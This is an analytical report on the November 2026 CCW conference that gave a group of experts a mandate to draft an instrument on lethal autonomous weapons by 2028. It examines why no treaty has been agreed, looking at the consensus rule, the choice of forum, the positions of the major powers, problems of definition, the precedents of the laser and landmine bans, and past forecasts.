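- By Thursday evening delegates had put the main parts of the two-year plan in square brackets, the diplomatic sign for text that is still in dispute. "Consider and formulate" stood as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
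- On Friday afternoon the draft referred to a "framework protocol", a term nobody could explain, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached.
- During the night this became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that governments would presume to be a protocol, and then the same instrument without the presumption.
- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate".
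- By 3:30 a.m. both were gone, and the parties would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed the last change. He told the news agency AFP that some countries, which he did not name, had objected to "negotiate" and had settled on "elaborate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, AFP in The New Indian Express, 2026). Delegates emerged with the deal at about 4:30 a.m.

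The Group now has until 2028 to write a text that sets out how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should put those rules into practice. It will also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. In its report, the Group must recommend what legal status the text should have, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. It is to meet on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September 2027, and report to the parties' annual meeting in 2028. The parties also endorsed the elements of September 2026 as the Group's starting point, and agreed to add one full-time staff member to the convention's small support unit.

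The mandate goes further than the one from 2023 because the Group is now to write the instrument, not only its elements. The change in wording may matter little in practice, since governments that must agree on every sentence of a text will bargain over it whatever they call the process. The instrument's undecided legal status matters more. A mandate for a protocol would have limited the 2027 dispute to what to prohibit. The Group must now also agree by consensus on whether to recommend a protocol at all, so the United States or Russia can block the recommendation in 2028, just as they could block negotiations in 2026.

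### Reactions to the outcome

Officials responsible for the process presented the mandate as progress. Thöni said the parties had "agreed to launch the elaboration of an international instrument". He expected the work to determine which weapons the laws of war forbid and which ones states may keep under regulation. The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, was more guarded. According to ABC News, she spoke of a "significant achievement" but also of a glass half full or half empty, because Guterres had hoped for a binding deal that year.

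The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument. Before the meeting, it had urged governments to draft binding rules within a year. It was somewhat encouraged that an overwhelming majority had spoken for negotiations, and called this a strong signal.

Stop Killer Robots complained of "a watered-down mandate that fails to chart a clear path" to a binding instrument. The New Indian Express reported that Verity Coyle, deputy director for arms at Human Rights Watch, called the result disappointing and said it did not provide the urgent action needed to agree on new rules. Some governments that had wanted more sounded just as impatient. Ambassador Frederico Meyer said "technology is moving faster than diplomacy"; his country, Brazil, had co-sponsored the one-year plan.

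Belgium, another of the seven, had warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would significantly weaken confidence in the CCW's ability to deal with contemporary threats. On the morning the conference ended, Løvold concluded that countries serious about binding rules would have to pursue them elsewhere.

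## Why has no treaty been agreed?

The immediate reason is that supporters have kept the talks in the CCW, where any party can block a treaty, and the United States and Russia have done so. The supporters, a large majority, could have negotiated elsewhere, as governments did on landmines. They seem to have stayed mainly because the countries that object are the ones they most want to bind. Critics say that autonomous weapons are hard to define and that the campaign relied too much on its experience with simpler weapons.

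### How a few states used the consensus rule

In November 2026, Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said about a dozen governments, including the United States, Israel and Russia, opposed a binding treaty (Edwards, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, 2026). The campaign counted 130 in favour.

The group of objectors has changed over time. Busby and Cuthbertson's *'Killer robots' ban blocked by US and Russia at UN meeting* (2018) named South Korea and Australia alongside those three as the countries that had blocked progress after a week of talks that year. At the 2021 Review Conference, Human Rights Watch counted Britain among the opponents of a protocol. India also doubted the need for a treaty, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021).

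Russia has used the rule to obstruct the meetings themselves. In March 2022 its diplomats could not travel to Geneva, ostensibly because of sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia refused to adopt the agenda. The Group of Governmental Experts lost two of its five days to this dispute and spent the rest in closed informal sessions. In July Russia and India interrupted an NGO speaker, arguing that civil society had no right to comment on the draft report. The chair let the speaker continue after many governments, including the United States, objected to the interruption. Human Rights Watch wrote that most governments wanted 20 days of meetings in 2023, but Russia and a few others did not agree. A dispute over the rights of observers held up the November 2026 conference on its first day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*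 (2026).

Løvold reported that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which supports a treaty, blamed the consensus principle for "an empty agreement" at that conference. The rule explains how the objectors won, but it doesn't apply outside the CCW, and governments adopted the laser ban under the same rule in 1995, once the United States had dropped its opposition.

### Why willing governments have not gone elsewhere

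In a November 2022 report, Human Rights Watch urged governments to move the treaty negotiations out of the Convention on Conventional Weapons. The report covers the treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, each of which took 7 to 15 months from the start of the process to adoption. For the first two, the organisers gave full rights in the final talks only to governments that had endorsed a declaration supporting the goal. The rules of both talks allowed decisions on substance by a two-thirds vote, but no such vote was needed. Human Rights Watch believes the possibility of a vote encouraged governments to compromise.

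Some governments had told the organisation privately that leaving the Geneva talks might look like bad faith, because they had long called for progress there. The organisation also expected governments to worry that a treaty negotiated outside the UN would carry less authority, or that the major military powers would stay away. Its answer on authority is convincing, since the landmine treaty, which was negotiated outside the UN, had 164 member states by then and the CCW had only 126.

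Human Rights Watch's answer about the military powers is weaker. More than half of the countries with stockpiles of cluster munitions took part in the Oslo Process, along with two-thirds of the producers and users. But no nuclear-armed state joined the talks on the nuclear ban treaty, and the leading developers of autonomous weapons might also stay away from negotiations. Human Rights Watch fell back on the argument that a strong treaty would stigmatise the weapons even in countries that did not join.

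Verity Coyle, later of Human Rights Watch, had made a similar appeal in December 2021, telling Fortune (2021) that the 60 or so countries in favour of a ban needed to decide on "starting a parallel process". None of them started one. By contrast, Canada's foreign minister had invited governments in October 1996 to return by the end of 1997 to sign a landmine treaty, and Norway had announced the Oslo Process on the last day of the failed 2006 Review Conference.

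In 2020, Wareham saw no core group of governments ready to lead, but one may have formed since. Seven countries proposed a one-year negotiation in October 2026. All but Panama had belonged to the core group for at least one of the three earlier treaties, and Austria, Ireland and Mexico had belonged to all three. They know how to run a process outside the CCW, but they proposed a protocol within it.

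Governments that want a treaty would probably have enough support to negotiate one outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Only 46 governments endorsed the declaration that began the Oslo Process on cluster munitions in February 2007, while over 70 have said they would negotiate from the current text on autonomous weapons. It is less clear how many of those 70 would do so without the United States and Russia.

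The General Assembly has also avoided the choice by leaving any negotiation to the CCW. It did hold consultations in New York in 2025, which were meant to cover human rights, ethics and security because these had received less attention in Geneva, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).

### What the United States, Russia and China want

American officials argue that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. During the New York consultations, a spokesperson for the Pentagon said it had "not been convinced that existing law is insufficient", according to KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*. The spokesperson added that the weapons might be less dangerous to civilians than conventional ones. The United States does accept voluntary written guidance. In March 2022 it led a group of six states that proposed principles and best practices,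 while Britain proposed a manual.

Two American law professors, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, had made a fuller case along these lines in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013). They argued that soldiers often harm civilians out of fear, panic or vengeance, which machines do not feel, and that machines might also identify targets better and use less force. If governments banned even research, they argued, nobody would find out whether this was true. They also gave practical reasons for autonomy. Incoming missiles can be too fast for a person to respond to, and an enemy can jam the radio link between a weapon and its operator.

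They rejected the argument that someone must always be personally to blame for an unlawful killing. In their view, the laws of war work mainly by holding an army or state responsible, and it would be wrong to give up a real reduction in deaths so that there is always an individual to prosecute.

Russia makes the humanitarian argument more bluntly. In July 2022 its delegates told the Group that autonomous weapons, unlike people, cannot "panic". Cuba replied that panic may be a good quality in a person, and Panama said the meeting was not a place to promote arms. Russia opposed any new rules at that time. Løvold wrote that by October 2026 Russia and the United States had made clear that they preferred open-ended discussions to negotiations, and voluntary guidelines to a protocol.

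The campaign's reply is that governments disagree about what existing law requires, so they need to clarify it. The history of the ban on blinding lasers supports this. Human Rights Watch noted that Sweden and India both thought these weapons were already illegal but still wanted a protocol. Sweden argued that a general principle is not enough to settle whether a particular new weapon is lawful. The campaign's argument doesn't answer the American claim about civilians, which depends on how the weapons perform in combat.

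China's position is between the two sides. In 2018 it said it wanted to ban only the use of the weapons, which would leave it free to develop, build and stockpile them. China could therefore support a ban without falling behind the United States and Russia in research. The laser protocol is similarly limited, and China praised it for making an inhumane weapon illegal before anyone had used it. But according to Amnesty International, China joined the United States, Russia and India in 2025 in preferring national guidelines or existing law. It abstained in the General Assembly's committee vote in October 2026.

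The weapons' military value also affects governments that dislike them in principle. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, observes that many of these governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of them because they sympathise with its defence against Russia. It is hard for them to stigmatise the weapons while Ukraine relies on them.

Military interest in a weapon does not always stop a government from supporting a ban, as the American reversal on blinding lasers showed. South Korea and Australia, which helped to block progress in 2018, were not among the five countries that voted against negotiations in October 2026. But the Pentagon kept its other lasers in 1995, and it would have to give up far more under a ban on autonomous weapons.

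### The trouble with definitions

Crootof (2015) complained in *The Killer Robots Are Here* that nobody had yet offered a coherent legal definition of autonomy in weapons, and that people therefore confused legal, ethical and political arguments. Lundgren and Wood (2026) still found no widely agreed definition in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The most common one is so broad that it covers even landmines.

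Narrow definitions can suit the governments that write them. In 2017 the British defence ministry called a system autonomous only if it was "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Under this definition, it could say that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It has since softened the definition.

Anderson and Waxman predicted that agreement on what to prohibit would be "unattainable", because engineers automate weapons a little at a time. They imagined a small armed robot that scouts ahead of infantry. At first it only points out threats, and a soldier decides whether to fire. A later version fires unless the soldier stops it, and the next needs permission only when it predicts a lot of harm to civilians. It isn't obvious which of these steps a treaty should forbid.

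The campaign has argued since 2013 that negotiators settle definitions last. This is roughly what happened in the talks on blinding lasers. Governments disagreed about whether to prohibit blinding as a method of war or only the weapons made for it, before agreeing to prohibit lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently.

The campaign's view also fits the events of 2026 better than the sceptics' does. The Group agreed on a description of the weapons in September. Lundgren and Wood consider it far too broad, because a weapon built to destroy equipment can also kill people when debris falls on an inhabited area. But on the last night of the November conference, delegates were arguing about the mandate, not this description. So disagreement over definitions explains little about why there is no treaty. Definitions matter more for what a treaty could contain, because it is easier to write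 rules for human control than to ban a class of weapons that has no clear definition.

### Whether the precedents misled the campaign

The campaign modeled its early plans closely on the laser ban. In November 2015 Human Rights Watch asked governments to agree on a negotiating mandate at the December 2016 Review Conference and to conclude a protocol within one or two years.

Crootof replied within weeks in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), which combined her own study of past weapons bans with a similar one by Sean Watts and listed twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. For example, it helps if the weapon is ineffective or easy to replace, if armies do not yet have it, if it causes needless suffering, and if the ban is narrow and violations are easy to detect. The laser ban met many of these conditions. It was narrow, and armies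 could still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. Only one of the twelve, the involvement of civil society, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons.

The public has remained on the campaign's side, as Crootof's one favourable condition would suggest, but its support has not persuaded the governments that object to a treaty. Løvold reported that in a survey published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2026, 94 per cent of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons.

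The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer sympathised with the campaign but criticised it. Sauer had argued for a ban in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (2016). In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, the two warned against relying on the argument that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, because if that is what makes the weapons unlawful, better software would make them acceptable. They preferred an argument from human dignity, which does not depend on how well the machine works.

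They also compared the campaign with the ones against blinding lasers and landmines, and concluded that it had copied them too closely. Its members were as good as the earlier campaigners at briefing diplomats and building coalitions. But the earlier campaigns had simple messages (blinding is cruel, mines maim civilians), and the landmine campaign also had photographs of victims and data from field hospitals. Autonomous weapons leave no characteristic wound and may look the same as remote-controlled ones. The phrase "killer robots" attracted attention but made the problem sound like science fiction. No influential government had taken the lead, and they thought the 30 states then calling for a ban were too few to leave the CCW and negotiate a treaty elsewhere.

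Rosert and Sauer recommended that the campaign ask for a legal duty to keep weapons under human control, as it had begun to do in November 2019. They also wanted the campaign to press the CCW to take votes, since the convention does not strictly require consensus. Voting would remove the veto while keeping the talks in the CCW, but governments that expect to lose would presumably object to it.

People also disagree about what the landmine precedent shows. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015), a comment published by the Yale Law Journal, uses the 1996 protocol that restricted mines as a model for regulation. Human Rights Watch thinks the protocol failed and that its failure made a full ban necessary.

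The campaign's supporters still rely on the precedents. Human Rights Watch admitted in 2015 that lasers were a single type of weapon and would not have transformed warfare, but argued that these differences made a ban on autonomous weapons more urgent. Bonnie Docherty said in 2022 that there was "ample precedent" for negotiating in another forum, Common Dreams reported. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a campaigners' guide by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, recommends keeping the basic approach but adopting new messages, partners and tactics for harder times.

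Crootof answered the claim of urgency well by noting that a greater need for a ban does not make governments more willing to accept one. Human Rights Watch did make an argument that addressed governments' interests. Participants in a 1991 ICRC meeting expected rich countries to keep their lead in blinding lasers for 20 or 30 years at most. That expectation helped persuade armies that they would be safer if nobody had these weapons. The same reasoning could apply to cheap autonomous drones, but so far it has not persuaded the United States or Russia.

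The campaign therefore misjudged how soon the major powers might agree by relying on the case of lasers. The landmine precedent has not failed in the same way, because no group of governments has tried to follow it for autonomous weapons.

### What sceptics and forecasters predicted

Anderson and Waxman doubted a ban from the start, and later called one "unnecessary and dangerous" in *Lawfare*. They predicted that limits on the weapons would win wide but superficial support and have little effect on the countries most likely to build them. Anderson (2017) asked why a treaty was urgent for "merely hypothetical" weapons when governments showed little interest in one on cyber-weapons, which already existed. In October 2025, Liu wrote in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the Group might not reach consensus, and that even if it did, treaty negotiations might not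 begin until after 2026.

| Who | Prediction | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Waxman | Little support among likely developers | Held for the United States, Russia and Israel; China is a partial exception |
| Anderson and Waxman | No agreement on what to prohibit | Held, though the Group has agreed on a description of the weapons |
| Anderson and Waxman | Real autonomy will stay rare for the foreseeable future | Doubtful since the war in Ukraine |
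| Crootof | States will resist a ban but may accept regulation | First part held; second part open |
| Liu | The Group might not reach consensus | It did, by leaving out the disputed bans |
| Liu | Negotiations might not start until after 2026 | Almost certain to hold |

The sceptics were right about the politics but less reliable about the technology. Anderson's description of the weapons as hypothetical was defensible in 2017 but did not remain so. Anderson and Waxman did foresee that jamming might push designers towards autonomy, which has happened to some extent with drones in Ukraine. Their alternative to a treaty, for armies to develop shared codes of conduct gradually, has also made slow progress. Human Rights Watch pointed out in 2022 that the CCW had not produced even voluntary commitments.

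Users of the forecasting site Metaculus have been estimating since November 2021 how likely the United States is to sign a treaty prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons before 2031. Their estimate fell from 11 per cent in December 2024, with 46 forecasters, to 5 per cent by October 2025, with 48 (crule, *Will the United States sign a Treaty*, 2021). These are small groups, and other countries could conclude a treaty without the United States.

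Metaculus users also expected the weapons later than the campaign did. In August 2025 they forecast when any G-20 member would first field lethal weapons that work with no person involved. Their median answer was May 2031, based on only 17 forecasters. A year later Stop Killer Robots wrote that armies were already deploying such weapons. The forecasters and the campaign may have had different weapons in mind.

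### What kind of treaty the explanations allow

If the consensus rule were the only obstacle, supporters would probably have a strong treaty by now, though without the major powers. There are enough of them to negotiate one, and several have negotiated without those powers before. If the obstacle were difficulty over definitions, states would more likely have agreed a weak treaty that included the major powers and was vague enough for each government to interpret for itself. Crootof compared autonomous weapons with earlier ones and also expected states to regulate what they would not prohibit.

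The weapons' military value may keep the main developers out of a treaty, but other governments could still agree one without them. The best explanation for the lack of any treaty is that these governments have insisted on a binding text while negotiating in the CCW, where the developers can block it. If they stay in the CCW and the American and Russian positions do not change, they can expect at most a voluntary document or a weak protocol in 2028. If they leave, they can probably get stronger rules, but the United States and Russia would be unlikely to accept them.
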